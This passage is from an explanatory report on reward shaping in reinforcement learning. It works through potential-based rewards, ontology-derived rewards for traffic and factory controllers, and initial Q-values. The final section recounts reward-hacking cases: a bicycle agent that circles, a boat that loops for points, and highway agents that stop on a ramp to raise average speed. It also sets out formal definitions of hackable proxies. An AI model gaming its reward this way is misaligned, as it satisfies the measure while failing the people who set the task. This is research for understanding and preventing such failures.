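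| 144 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.92 | 12.08 |
| 200 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.94 | 12.06 |

With the share as base reward, the ambulance goes first only if w exceeds 144. For weights between 12 and 144, the efficiency rate is higher for the ambulance, but the controller still releases the cars. With the number as base reward, no weight puts the ambulance first, because the cars lead by 11 and e is at most 1. The designer would have to multiply e by more than 11 before any weight could change the choice.

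These two base rewards rank the actions identically because one is the other divided by 13. Engineers who set a weight of 200 in the ontology would therefore get opposite behaviour from two programs that differ only in their units. In terms of the wider family that Skalse and colleagues describe, the same e is harmless for one base reward and harmful for the other.

The table covers a single step. If the controller also counts the next step, when it releases the other road, putting the ambulance first only delays the cars and lowers the total number-based reward by 11 × (1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 this is 1.1, which no weight can overcome. For γ = 0.95 it is 0.55, and a weight above about 41 puts the ambulance first. So the weight needed also depends on how far ahead the agent looks.

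Both calculations assume that the denominator includes the vehicles on both roads. But Ghanadbashi's formula allows a different set of observations for each action. If the controller counts only the vehicles on the road it is about to release, the efficiency rate is w/w = 1 for the ambulance and 12/12 = 1 for the cars. The weights cancel, so the ontology has no effect on the choice.

### A reward for standing still

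OntoDeM uses the *state similarity reward* when it detects an unforeseen situation and has no stored goal that fits it. The reward is 1/D, where D is the difference between a number that describes the current state and the same number one step earlier. Ghanadbashi intends the reward to return the environment to a familiar condition.

If the number is the count of waiting vehicles, a change of ten earns 0.1 and a change of one earns 1. If it can take fractional values, a change of 0.01 earns 100. The reward grows without limit as the change approaches zero, and is undefined at zero. By contrast, a potential-based reward for remaining in state s is γΦ(s) − Φ(s), which is finite, and zero without discounting. The state similarity reward also fails the loop check on every loop, because it is always positive.

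Suppose an accident has left 40 vehicles waiting. A controller that clears ten at each step earns 0.4 over four steps, while one that clears a single vehicle at each step earns 4. The formula compares each state with the previous one, which is also jammed, so the controller earns the most by keeping the jam nearly constant. Ghanadbashi also gives a rule for traffic congestion, which is more sensible than the formula because it requires the controller to get the vehicles on the congested road moving.

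A potential could express the intended preference by comparing the current state with the last normal one. If ten waiting vehicles are normal, a jam of 40 has a potential of −30. With γ = 0.9, returning to normal in one step earns an added reward of 30. Staying in the jam for ever earns 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + …, which also totals 30 after discounting. The agent gets an early reward for recovering, but the base reward still determines whether recovery is worthwhile.

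Ghanadbashi also lets experts decide how to combine 1/D with the base reward, and suggests the agent could prioritize similarity. Similarity would then be the agent's main objective, and the theorem about added rewards would no longer apply.

### Labels that set new objectives

Belief labels mark properties in the ontology as positive, negative or neutral. OntoDeM maximises positive properties, minimises negative ones and ignores neutral ones. Ghanadbashi, Zarchini and Golpayegani (2024), in *Advancing Sustainable Manufacturing*, applied this to a simulated factory, where an agent chooses which order to process next and which machine to use. They defined only one reward by hand, the average utilisation of the machines, and derived the others from the labels. The derived rewards for choosing an order are based on its due date, waiting time and priority.

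The method trains separate learners on the new rewards. The learners that choose orders never receive the utilisation reward, so the new rewards replace the base reward for that decision instead of adding to it. The best policy for short waiting times may therefore not be the best for utilisation.

The factory results show such a trade-off. In one version, several learners voted on each decision, and in the other they didn't. Compared with a baseline that mostly used fixed or random rules, the changes averaged over four scenarios were:

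| Measure | Without voting | With voting |
|---|---|---|
| Machine utilisation | +11% | +16% |
| Orders processed | +12% | +17% |
| Waiting time | −9% | −1% |
| Failed orders | −54% | −32% |

Voting did better on utilisation, the only reward the researchers had defined in advance. They still considered the version without voting the greater improvement, and suggested that simple voting had failed to balance conflicting rewards. The labels can't be used to determine which version was better, because they give each property a direction but no size.

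Even the direction of an ontology-derived reward can be ambiguous. The ontology labels priority as negative because many high-priority orders make processing more complex, so the derived reward minimises priority. The agent should process urgent orders first if this refers to the orders still in the queue, but leave them until last if it refers to the order the agent picks. *Advancing Sustainable Manufacturing* uses the queue-based interpretation for due dates, so "maximising" means choosing the order with the earliest due date.

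### Why ambulances belong in the base reward

Ghanadbashi's base reward r for traffic adds up waiting times regardless of vehicle type. Suppose an ambulance waits on one road and a car on the other, with all else equal. Releasing either first is optimal under r. A policy-preserving added reward must keep both choices optimal, so it can't make the optimal controller favour the ambulance even in a tie. Where releasing the cars first is better under r, the optimal controller must still do so.

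The logarithmic potential shows how the preference cancels. Take the ambulance with a weight of 200 and the twelve cars, without discounting:

| Order of release | First added reward | Second added reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance, then cars | 2.80 | 2.56 | 5.36 |
| Cars, then ambulance | 0.06 | 5.30 | 5.36 |

The first reward strongly encourages the controller to release the ambulance, but the second fully offsets that incentive. Raising the weight to 2,000 would increase both totals by the same amount.

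If the base reward ignores vehicle type, reward augmentation therefore has to change the optimal policy to do what Ghanadbashi wants. Vehicle priority is part of the task, so the designer should state it in the base reward, for example by multiplying each vehicle's waiting time by its importance weight. One second of an ambulance's waiting time then always counts as much as w seconds of a car's, where w is the ratio of the ambulance's weight to the car's.

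The efficiency rate provides no such fixed exchange rate. Releasing an ambulance with a weight of 10 earns 0.83 if two cars are waiting on the other road, but only 0.45 if twelve are. The ambulance's priority therefore falls as traffic builds, which is when it is likely to need priority most.

With a weighted base reward, engineers can calculate which action scores higher. Ghanadbashi's simulated lights have a minimum green phase of five seconds and a yellow phase of two. Releasing the ambulance first therefore delays twelve cars by seven seconds each, or 84 car-seconds. If the cars need 24 seconds to clear, releasing them first delays the ambulance by 26 seconds, including the yellow phase. Releasing the ambulance first scores higher if its weight exceeds 84/26, or about 3.2.

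Designers who don't want to fix this number in advance can keep the ambulance's delay as a separate component of the reward, as in the multi-objective approach that Mannion and colleagues describe. Either way, evaluators have to judge the result as a change of task. In this example, total unweighted waiting rises from 26 to 84 seconds when the ambulance goes first, as the engineers intended.

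## Can a policy-preserving reward still change what an agent learns?

The theorem on potential-based rewards guarantees that they leave the optimal policies unchanged, but it doesn't determine which policy a training run will produce. Q-learning converges to the optimal Q-values from any initial values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, and the policy at that point depends on what the agent has tried, so a potential can change the policy by influencing what the agent tries.

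Bahrpeyma points out that proofs of policy preservation show that shaping is safe but don't establish that it helps. These proofs are also of little use for predicting the outcome of training when agents use neural networks. *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that deep Q-networks, which estimate Q-values with a neural network, had no proven guarantee of reaching an optimal policy even without shaping.

### Shaping as a head start

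In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), Wiewiora proved the equivalence mentioned earlier by comparing two Q-learning agents that each store a Q-value for every state-action pair in a table. One trains on r + f. The other trains on r alone, but its initial Q-values for each state s are higher by Φ(s).

Suppose both agents take the same action, which moves them from a state with potential 2 to a state with potential 5. The base reward is 0, γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5.

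| Agent | Q-value before | Error | Q-value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on r + f | 0 | (0.9 × 5 − 2) + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Trained on r, with a head start | 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 3.25 |

Both Q-values rise by 1.25, so the second agent's is still higher by 2. The same argument applies to every later update, so as long as the two agents have the same experiences, their Q-values in state s differ by Φ(s).

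That difference is the same for every action in the state, so the agents also choose actions the same way if they only compare Q-values within a state, as most agents do. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, an ε-greedy agent does the same except for an occasional random choice, and a softmax agent takes actions with higher Q-values more often.

Wiewiora concluded that designers who store Q-values in a table can skip shaping and start those values at Φ. Setting the initial values is harder with a neural network, and shaping is a practical substitute.

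The equivalence also means that a potential can do as much harm as bad initial values. If an agent has to find a goal and its Q-values start too low, the time it needs to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. When one action's value rises, it may stay above the others, so the agent repeats that action instead of trying the rest. If the values start too high, an action's value drops when the agent tries it, so the agent moves on to another. In environments without randomness, this keeps the search time polynomial.

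### How a short training run can end elsewhere

In an invented task, an agent starts at a fork. The left path leads to a reward of 1 and the right path to a reward of 2, each after one more step. The designer wrongly believes left is better, so they give the left state a potential of 1 and the right state a potential of −1. The start and end have a potential of 0, and γ is 1. The agent begins with all Q-values at 0, has a learning rate of 0.1 and chooses at random 5% of the time.

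The agent's first move left raises the Q-value of Left to 0.1, and its first move right lowers the Q-value of Right to −0.1. After either move, it prefers Left and goes right only by random choice, in 2.5% of runs through the task.

The agent comes to prefer Right only once the Q-value of Right exceeds that of Left, which settles at 1. This takes 21 visits to the right path, or about 840 runs on average. If the designer stops training after 500 runs, the agent will almost always still be going left, for half the reward it could get. With the two potentials swapped, it goes right almost from the beginning. In both cases, the optimal policy is to go right.

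### The scale and offset of a potential

Even a potential that ranks the states correctly can fail to guide the agent. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, examined the first update that an agent makes. If every Q-value starts at q₀, the first update raises the Q-value of an action only if

r + f > (1 − γ)q₀

An agent that compares Q-values will repeat an action whose value has risen and avoid one whose value has fallen. The designer therefore wants f to push good moves above this threshold and bad moves below it. The threshold depends on the base reward and the initial Q-values.

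An experiment on a 25 by 25 grid shows how much this matters. The agent had to cross the grid, and the potential was the optimal value function, so the best moves earned a shaped reward of 0 and all others earned a negative one. Agents whose Q-values started at 1 or −1 still hadn't learned the route after 100,000 steps. Agents that started at 0 learned quickly, but their performance took longer to stabilise because they couldn't tell a good move from an untried one. A slightly pessimistic start, 0.01 away from 0, solved that problem.

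Designers can get the same benefit by adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. Adding c changes each reward by −(1 − γ)c and keeps the ranking of the states the same. If each step gives a reward of −1, the Q-values start at 0 and γ is 0.95, a constant of −20 adds 1 to every reward, which cancels the −1.

Rescaling the potential doesn't work as well. In a task where the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, all the potentials must lie within a range of 1, or the agent gets the wrong signal on its last step.

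Müller and Kudenko tested different offsets on three tasks:

| Task | Base reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid | 1 at the goal, 0 otherwise | Only the offset that matched the initial Q-values led to the best route within 250,000 steps |
| Crossing a grid | −1 per step | Only the matching offset worked, and only in some runs |
| Balancing a pole on a cart (deep Q-network) | +1 per step | Offsets that lowered the reward or left it alone sped up learning, and those that raised it ruined performance |
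| Driving a car out of a valley (deep Q-network) | −1 per step | Only adding 0 or 1 to each reward solved the task reliably, and adding 1 worked best |

The grid potential was a perfect guide to the goal, so the failures with other offsets came from the mismatch, not from poor guidance. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a related finding by Dann and colleagues (2022) that the learning speed of ε-greedy agents depends on how optimistic the initial values are compared with the potentials.

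No offset fully corrects a potential that varies smoothly, such as −ln(1 + Q) from the traffic example, where Q is the weighted queue. With ten cars waiting and γ = 0.9, the controller receives an added reward of 0.33 if the queue shrinks to nine, 0.24 if it stays at ten and 0.16 if it grows to eleven. The added reward stays positive until the queue reaches fourteen. Shorter queues earn more, but a controller whose Q-values start at 0 may at first reinforce an action that makes the queue longer. As with the efficiency rate, this matters only if the base reward is on a small scale.

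An ontology may suggest another weak potential, which gives a few important states a high value and all others 0. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this worked poorly for subgoals, the intermediate states on the way to a goal. The agent gains the potential when it reaches a subgoal and loses it on the next step. They had better results with a potential that rises with each subgoal achieved and stays at the new level.

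### The last state of an episode

An *episode* is one run through a task, from start to finish. The added rewards cancel only if the final state has a potential of 0. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed how the optimal policy can change when that potential isn't 0. The agent can influence where the episode ends, so a potential left on the final state acts as an extra reward.

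Suppose γ is 1 and the agent can leave through one of two exits. Let c be the potential of the starting state.

| Exit | Base reward | Potential | Shaped return | Shaped return if final potentials are 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − c | 1 − c |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 − c | 0.5 − c |

The agent should take exit 1, but it learns to take exit 2 if the final potentials are left in place. Setting both to 0 makes exit 1 best again.

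Leaving out the added reward on the last step is not enough. If the state just before exit 2 also has a potential of 2, the agent has already received that amount by the time it gets there. The added reward on the last step has to be 0 − 2 to cancel it.

The correction can also add to the agent's reward. If a time limit ends a traffic simulation with ten cars waiting, the controller receives 2.40 on the last step, which offsets the reward it lost while the queue was building up.

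Although this correction preserves the optimal policy, it can mislead an agent during training. In Müller and Kudenko's grid with a penalty per step, the matching offset made all potentials strongly negative, so an agent earned a large reward whenever an episode ended, even by time-out. Some agents learned to return to the square where an earlier episode had timed out, and never found the goal before training ended.

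Ordinary shaping has no effect on R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and then calculates the best policy in that model. R-max assumes that any state it hasn't sampled enough has the highest possible value. The potentials of well-sampled states cancel within the calculation, so they never influence exploration. Grześ showed that only the potentials of under-sampled states matter, because the calculation stops at those states as if the episode ended there. If those potentials are zero or positive, R-max explores the more promising states first and keeps its theoretical guarantees.

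### Several agents learning at once

With a single agent, enough further training can undo the effect of a misleading potential, but several agents can settle permanently on a worse outcome. This can happen in a town where each junction has its own controller, because each controller's best timing depends on what its neighbours do.

Suppose two neighbouring controllers each choose between timing plans A and B. Both receive the same reward:

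| | Neighbour uses A | Neighbour uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Use A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Use B** | 0 | 6 |

The game has two Nash equilibria in which each controller sticks to one plan. Both controllers use A in the first and B in the second. The second is worse, but if only one controller abandons B, it gets 0 instead of 6.

Suppose a designer gives the state in which both junctions run plan B a potential of 8. Reaching that state adds 8 to the reward, and leaving it at the end of the episode subtracts 8. Until the controllers learn about the later subtraction, they greatly overestimate B, so both may settle on it. Once they learn about it, their estimate of B's value falls to 6, but by then each controller's neighbour almost always uses B. If the neighbour tries A 2.5% of the time, A yields an average reward of 0.25 and B yields 5.85, so neither controller switches. A potential of 8 on the state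 in which both run plan A would have favoured the better equilibrium.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged and that its equivalence to different initial Q-values also holds for several agents. They then trained 100 pairs of agents per experiment on a version of the coordination game described earlier. A match again paid 10 and a mismatch −10, but the safe reward was 9 instead of 5:

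| Added reward | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 72% coordination |
| Potentials that favour coordination | 100% coordination |
| Potentials that favour a mismatch | 0% coordination, with pairs taking the safe reward instead |
| Bonuses for entering certain states, the largest for a mismatch | Pairs learned to mismatch |

The misleading potentials led the agents to miss the best outcome but couldn't make them settle on a mismatch, because a mismatch is not an equilibrium. The bonuses could make them do so, because they were not potential-based and changed the game. The 72% applies only to this set-up, since unshaped pairs rarely coordinated in Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 experiments.

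The potential of the final state matters here too. Grześ used the same kind of game to show that mismatching becomes a new equilibrium if an episode ends at the mismatch and that state keeps a large potential.

Each agent can have its own potential function, but according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), that function must depend on the state, not on what the other agents do. Rewarding one agent for another's success breaks this condition. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if they both cooperated. If each player receives the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. A traffic engineer who adds the neighbours' waiting times to each controller's reward also changes the game, though the change may be justified.

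### The agent's own estimates as a potential

Since nobody knows the optimal value function before training, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, used the agent's current estimate of it as the potential:

Φ(s) = η × highest current Q(s, a)

The method requires choosing only the scale η and changing one line of code in a standard program. Because the potential changes with every update, no fixed potential can produce the same training.

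They proved that training with a table of Q-values converges if the scale η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), and that the final Q-values rank the actions in each state as they would without the added reward. For γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005. The best scale on Atari games was about 2, some 400 times higher, so the proof doesn't cover the version that worked best.

The researchers trained deep Q-networks on 40 games for 10 million steps each, with five runs per setting. Shaping improved the score by more than 10% in 21 games, more than doubling it in five of them, and lowered it in six. The median score, measured relative to human players, rose from 45% to 60%.

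These gains are probably somewhat inflated because Adamczyk and colleagues picked the best of six scales for each game after seeing the results. Some of the benefit may also come from faster updates. They showed that for a simpler learning method, shaping with scale η is the same as multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing all rewards by 1 + η. With η = 2, the learning rate would triple. Deep Q-networks behave in a more complicated way, but comparing the shaped agents with unshaped ones at higher learning rates would help show how much of the gain comes from faster updates.

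### When shaping provably saves experience

In 2003, Laud and DeJong offered an early explanation of why shaping can help. As Bahrpeyma describes it, they counted the decisions between an action and the first reward that provides useful information about that action. If shaping keeps this number small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task rather than the size of the whole environment.

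In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) proved that an agent can learn from fewer samples if it receives a rough guess of each state's optimal value, assuming the true value is at most β times the guess. Their algorithm uses the guess to set the size of exploration bonuses and to cap the agent's value estimates, rather than adding a potential-based reward.

The cap lets the agent rule out parts of the environment. Suppose a state has an optimal value of 10, and one of its actions earns nothing immediately and leads to a region where the guess is 3. With β = 2, the region can be worth at most 6, so the action can't be the best one. Once the agent has tried the action often enough to learn where it leads, it stops taking it. It also never has to explore states it could reach only through that action.

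Their result sets an upper limit on the *regret*, the total return that the agent loses during training compared with the optimal policy. The main part of this limit grows with the square root of the product of the number of remaining states and the number of episodes. Based on this part alone, if the guess rules out half the states, the agent needs about half as many episodes to reach the same average loss per episode.

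In simulated mazes, the savings were large when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end, because a good guess rules out the other half. They were much smaller when the agent started at one end and had only one way to go. Inaccurate guesses slowed learning considerably in corridors, where few routes lead to the goal, but did little harm in an open grid unless they were very inaccurate.

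Gupta and colleagues made these guesses by distorting the true optimal values, which a designer wouldn't have. In *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL*, Halconruy (2025) studies how an agent can learn such a guess. An ontology doesn't directly supply one, because its importance weights rank vehicles, while the proof requires an estimate of the future reward from each state, accurate to within a known factor.

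Gupta and colleagues note that designers rarely use potential-based rewards, which preserve the optimal policy, and usually write heuristic rewards that may change it.

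## How do agents exploit added rewards?

Heuristic rewards have produced odd behaviour since at least the 1990s. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent scores high on its training reward but does badly at the intended task. Three old cases recur in the literature, though some of the details are less clear in later retellings.

### A bicycle, a ball and a boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. According to Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, the only feedback the agent needed for balancing was a penalty when the bicycle fell over, and it took about 500 falls to learn.

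To get a bicycle-riding agent to a goal, Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for riding towards it but no penalty for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reproduce a passage in which the two researchers note that their reward function rewarded this behaviour. Forbes and colleagues instead describe small circles near the goal, which suggests that the agent had almost arrived.

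Suppose the agent earns 1 for every metre it gets closer to the goal, the goal is 1,000 metres away and the circle has a radius of 30 metres. On each lap, the agent gets 60 metres closer and then 60 metres farther away, so a lap earns 60. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000, but only once, while 17 laps earn 1,020. If the agent also lost 1 for every metre it moved away, a lap would earn nothing.

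However, seventeen laps of the loop cover 3.2 kilometres, and an agent that discounts future reward by more than about 0.04% per metre would still earn more by going straight. If such an agent circles anyway, it has learned a policy that earns less than the best one available.

Similarly, a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate, according to Forbes and colleagues, who cite Ng, Harada and Russell. Losing contact carried no penalty, so the robot could earn the reward again with each new touch. Murphy describes the same behaviour as a possibility, in which an agent switches back and forth between two states.

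In *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (2016), a simulated striker on a losing team received small rewards for moving to the ball and for dribbling from far out. It learned to walk up to the ball and stand on it, and scored 1.7 goals on average. A second agent, which had to reach a level of total reward that the small rewards alone couldn't provide, scored 74.

The striker on the ball also had the lower shaped reward, by a wide margin. It had stopped at a *local optimum*, a policy that small changes don't improve. This failure looks just like the vibrating robot's, but it has a different cause. If the intended behaviour would earn more shaped reward than the observed behaviour, the agent has failed to find the intended behaviour. If it would earn less, more training won't help, and the designer has to change the reward.

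OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a game in which players race boats around a course but score by hitting targets along the way. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. It could score from the same targets any number of times, and it lost nothing by never finishing the race.

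OpenAI's researchers used the game's own score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing the race. In the terms used here, the score was the base reward. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets somewhat differently, as a shaping reward that wasn't potential-based and so changed the optimal policy. The difference matters because policy-preserving shaping can't correct a flaw in the base reward.

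### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

Anecdotes don't show how often this happens or which mistakes are dangerous. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied it systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulated tasks: driving some of the cars on a highway, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. For each task they defined a "true" reward, which represents what the designer wants. They trained agents on nine *proxy* rewards that deliberately differed from the true ones, and measured both rewards. A shaped reward r + f is also a proxy in this sense.

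They sorted the proxies into three kinds, each of which has a counterpart in an ontology.

| What is wrong | Example from the traffic task | Counterpart in an ontology | Proxies | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Lane changes cost too little | The importance weights | 4 | 1 |
| The concept | Average speed replaces commuting time | The property that the reward measures | 4 | 3 |
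| The scope | The reward counts speed only near the merge | The roads and vehicles that the reward covers | 1 | 1 |

Pan and colleagues call the second kind "ontological", meaning that the proxy and the true reward capture the same idea through different quantities. This small sample suggests that a wrong concept is more dangerous than a wrong weight, but nine hand-picked proxies are too few to establish that, and the 5 failures out of 9 don't measure how often ordinary designers go wrong. Still, engineers who use an ontology have reason to spend at least as much time on which property to reward as on its weight. In the traffic-light example, a vehicle counts as waiting below 0.1 metres per second. A car that creeps forward at 0.2 metres per second therefore doesn't count as waiting, and no choice of weights will correct that.

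The clearest failure came from the highway, where cars on a ramp merge into the main traffic. The agent controls the acceleration of some of the cars, and the rest follow a model of human driving. The true reward is based on short commutes, while the proxy reward is based on high average speed. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

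Suppose 20 cars are on the highway at 30 metres per second and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges and everyone slows to 27, the average speed is 27. If it stops for good, the average is 20 × 30 / 21 = 28.6. Stopping gives the higher average, even though the passengers in that car never reach their destination.

### More capable agents, lower true reward

Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In several tasks, the larger networks did better on the proxy reward and worse on the true reward. In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain network size as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. They call this a *phase transition*. A designer extrapolating from a small model would get no warning of this drop.

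Besides larger networks, finer control, better information and longer training could also lower the true reward. When agents on the highway could set their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. In the epidemic, more testing gave the agent better information about infections, and the true reward tended to fall slightly. With longer training in a version of Riverraid where the proxy put too little weight on smooth flying, both rewards rose at first, and then the true reward declined. Pan and colleagues list this proxy as harmless, but only because larger networks caused no drop in the true reward.

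An exploit can look like sensible behavior. In the epidemic simulation, larger models imposed restrictions earlier, before intensive-care wards had begun to fill, and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. A public health official might well approve, but the proxy left out the true reward's penalty for the political unrest that restrictions can cause when people see no reason for them.

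In the insulin task, the proxy measured the patient's health risk, while the true reward measured the cost to a low-income patient. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger models reduced the risk further but used so much more insulin that their treatment cost more overall, which is a failure only if the cost to the patient counts as the true objective.

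To check whether the proxies were simply bad measures, Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over 30 runs of each agent. It was positive in most cases, including some where the true reward had dropped. Among the tasks they tested, only average speed on the highway correlated negatively with the true reward. A positive correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that optimizing a proxy will improve the true reward, and the theory has to provide a condition that does.

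### What would make a proxy safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict answer. Two rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite order:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards, and π and π′ are the policies. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and an agent that improves on one can never get worse on the other.

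Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but the designer gives each a weight of 1. The equal weights are unhackable because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same weights are hackable. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom then earns a higher proxy reward than cleaning the kitchen alone (2 instead of 1) but a lower true reward (2.5 instead of 3). Engineers who enter importance weights in an ontology face the same problem. Rough weights are good enough as long as no single item is truly worth more than a combination that the rough weights rank above it.

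The robot either cleans each room or doesn't, so it has only eight policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, some nontrivial pair of rewards is unhackable. But most agents can also choose at random, with any probabilities, which gives them infinitely many policies. Among all such policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return.

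An agent's expected return is linear in its *visit counts*. The visit count for a state and action is the expected number of times the agent takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. The expected return is the sum of each visit count multiplied by the reward for that state and action. Each policy therefore corresponds to a point in a space of visit counts, and the return from each reward function increases fastest in one fixed direction.

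Suppose the return from one reward increases towards the north and the return from another increases towards the north-east. A step of two units west and one unit north raises the first return and lowers the second. Such a step exists unless both directions are the same, and a policy that gives every action some probability can move slightly in any direction.

A potential-based f, the kind covered by the guarantee in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, preserves the whole ranking of policies, so r and r + f are unhackable. An f that changes the ranking anywhere makes them hackable, even if the best policy stays the same. For example, the ambulance bonus from the first section raised the Q-value of releasing the ambulance from 20 to 25, while the Q-value of releasing the cars stayed at 30. The controller could also face a later, separate decision that is worth 7 if it chooses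 correctly.

| Policy | Return under r | Return under r + f |
|---|---|---|
| Cars first, later decision right | 37 | 37 |
| Cars first, later decision wrong | 30 | 30 |
| Ambulance first, later decision right | 27 | 32 |

The first policy is best under both rewards. But a training run that moves from the second policy to the third gains 2 in shaped reward and loses 3 in base reward. If training stops there, the agent is worse at the task than it was with the second policy.

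Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is conservative. It counts any pair of policies, including pairs that no training run would pass through, and doesn't depend on how much true reward the agent loses. The same result holds when the comparison is restricted to policies that score well on the proxy. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible path of training, but it doesn't show that a given proxy will do harm.

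### Why a proxy first helps and then harms

In several experiments, the true reward rises along with the proxy at first and then falls. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to become a bad guide once people optimise for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a geometric explanation for this fall.

The visit counts of all possible policies form a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat faces and corners. Training on a proxy reward moves the agent through this shape in the direction that increases the proxy return. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward, the true return rises too. Eventually the agent reaches a face and can't go any farther that way. It can still gain proxy reward by sliding along the face, but if the new direction is more than 90 degrees from that of the true reward,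 the true return falls.

A hypothetical junction shows how an added reward can change what an agent learns. Three buses and four cars are waiting, and the lights have 60 seconds of green. A bus needs 20 seconds and a car needs 10. The base reward is 1 for each bus released. Because buses are rare, the designer adds a reward of 1 for each car released to give the controller more to learn from.

| Stage of training | Buses | Cars | Green time used | Base reward | Shaped reward |
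|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 0 | 0 s | 0 | 0 |
| Early | 1 | 1 | 30 s | 1 | 2 |
| All green time in use | 2 | 2 | 60 s | 2 | 4 |
| Fully trained | 1 | 4 | 60 s | 1 | 5 |

While there is spare green time, the controller can release more buses and more cars, and the added reward works as the designer hoped. Once all the green time is in use, the controller can increase its reward only by replacing a bus with two cars. The best policy for the task, which releases three buses and no cars, has a shaped reward of only 3.

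The picture also suggests why capable agents do worse in the experiments by Pan and colleagues. A weak agent may never get past the third row because it is still learning to use the green time at all, while a stronger one reaches the corner. The picture could also explain some of the abrupt changes, because the best policy for a linear reward lies at a corner, and two corners can correspond to quite different behaviour. This is an interpretation that Pan and colleagues did not test.

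### A correlation that holds only in ordinary traffic

If nearly every proxy is hackable, calling one hackable doesn't help a designer choose between them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, such as the way people drive now. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy achieves.

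The highway example fits this definition well. When people drive, fast traffic and short commutes go together, because drivers rarely stop on a ramp to let others pass. Average speed would therefore seem a sensible measure to a designer who looks at ordinary traffic. An agent that optimises average speed then learns behaviour absent from that traffic, and the correlation breaks down. The result is worse than human driving, so it counts as hacking. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between the same two quantities, but they measured it on the agents they had trained.

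*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. In the bus example, the two rewards are hackable under the strict definition if the base reward can fall from 2 to 1 while the shaped reward rises from 4 to 5. Under the newer definition, the trained controller is hacking its reward if the lights it replaced released two buses per cycle. If they released only one bus every other cycle, the controller is a disappointing improvement.

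An ontology can break down in the same way. Experts choose its concepts and importance weights from what they know about current traffic, so their choices are likely to be sound for those conditions. But a controller that learns by trial and error may produce situations the experts have never seen.

### Why imperfect rewards often work

Many people still get good results with heuristic rewards. OpenAI acknowledges in its report on the boat that imperfect proxies often work well. Forbes and colleagues mention the success of shaped rewards in the complex video game Dota 2. Larger networks caused no drop in true reward in four of the nine cases that Pan and colleagues tested.

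One of those four was a version of Riverraid in which the agent earned reward for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Better agents shot less but survived longer, and a plane that keeps flying passes checkpoints, which earn points. The agents therefore had to do much of the task to earn the proxy reward, except for some that found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the simulation continued. Those agents survived without flying anywhere.

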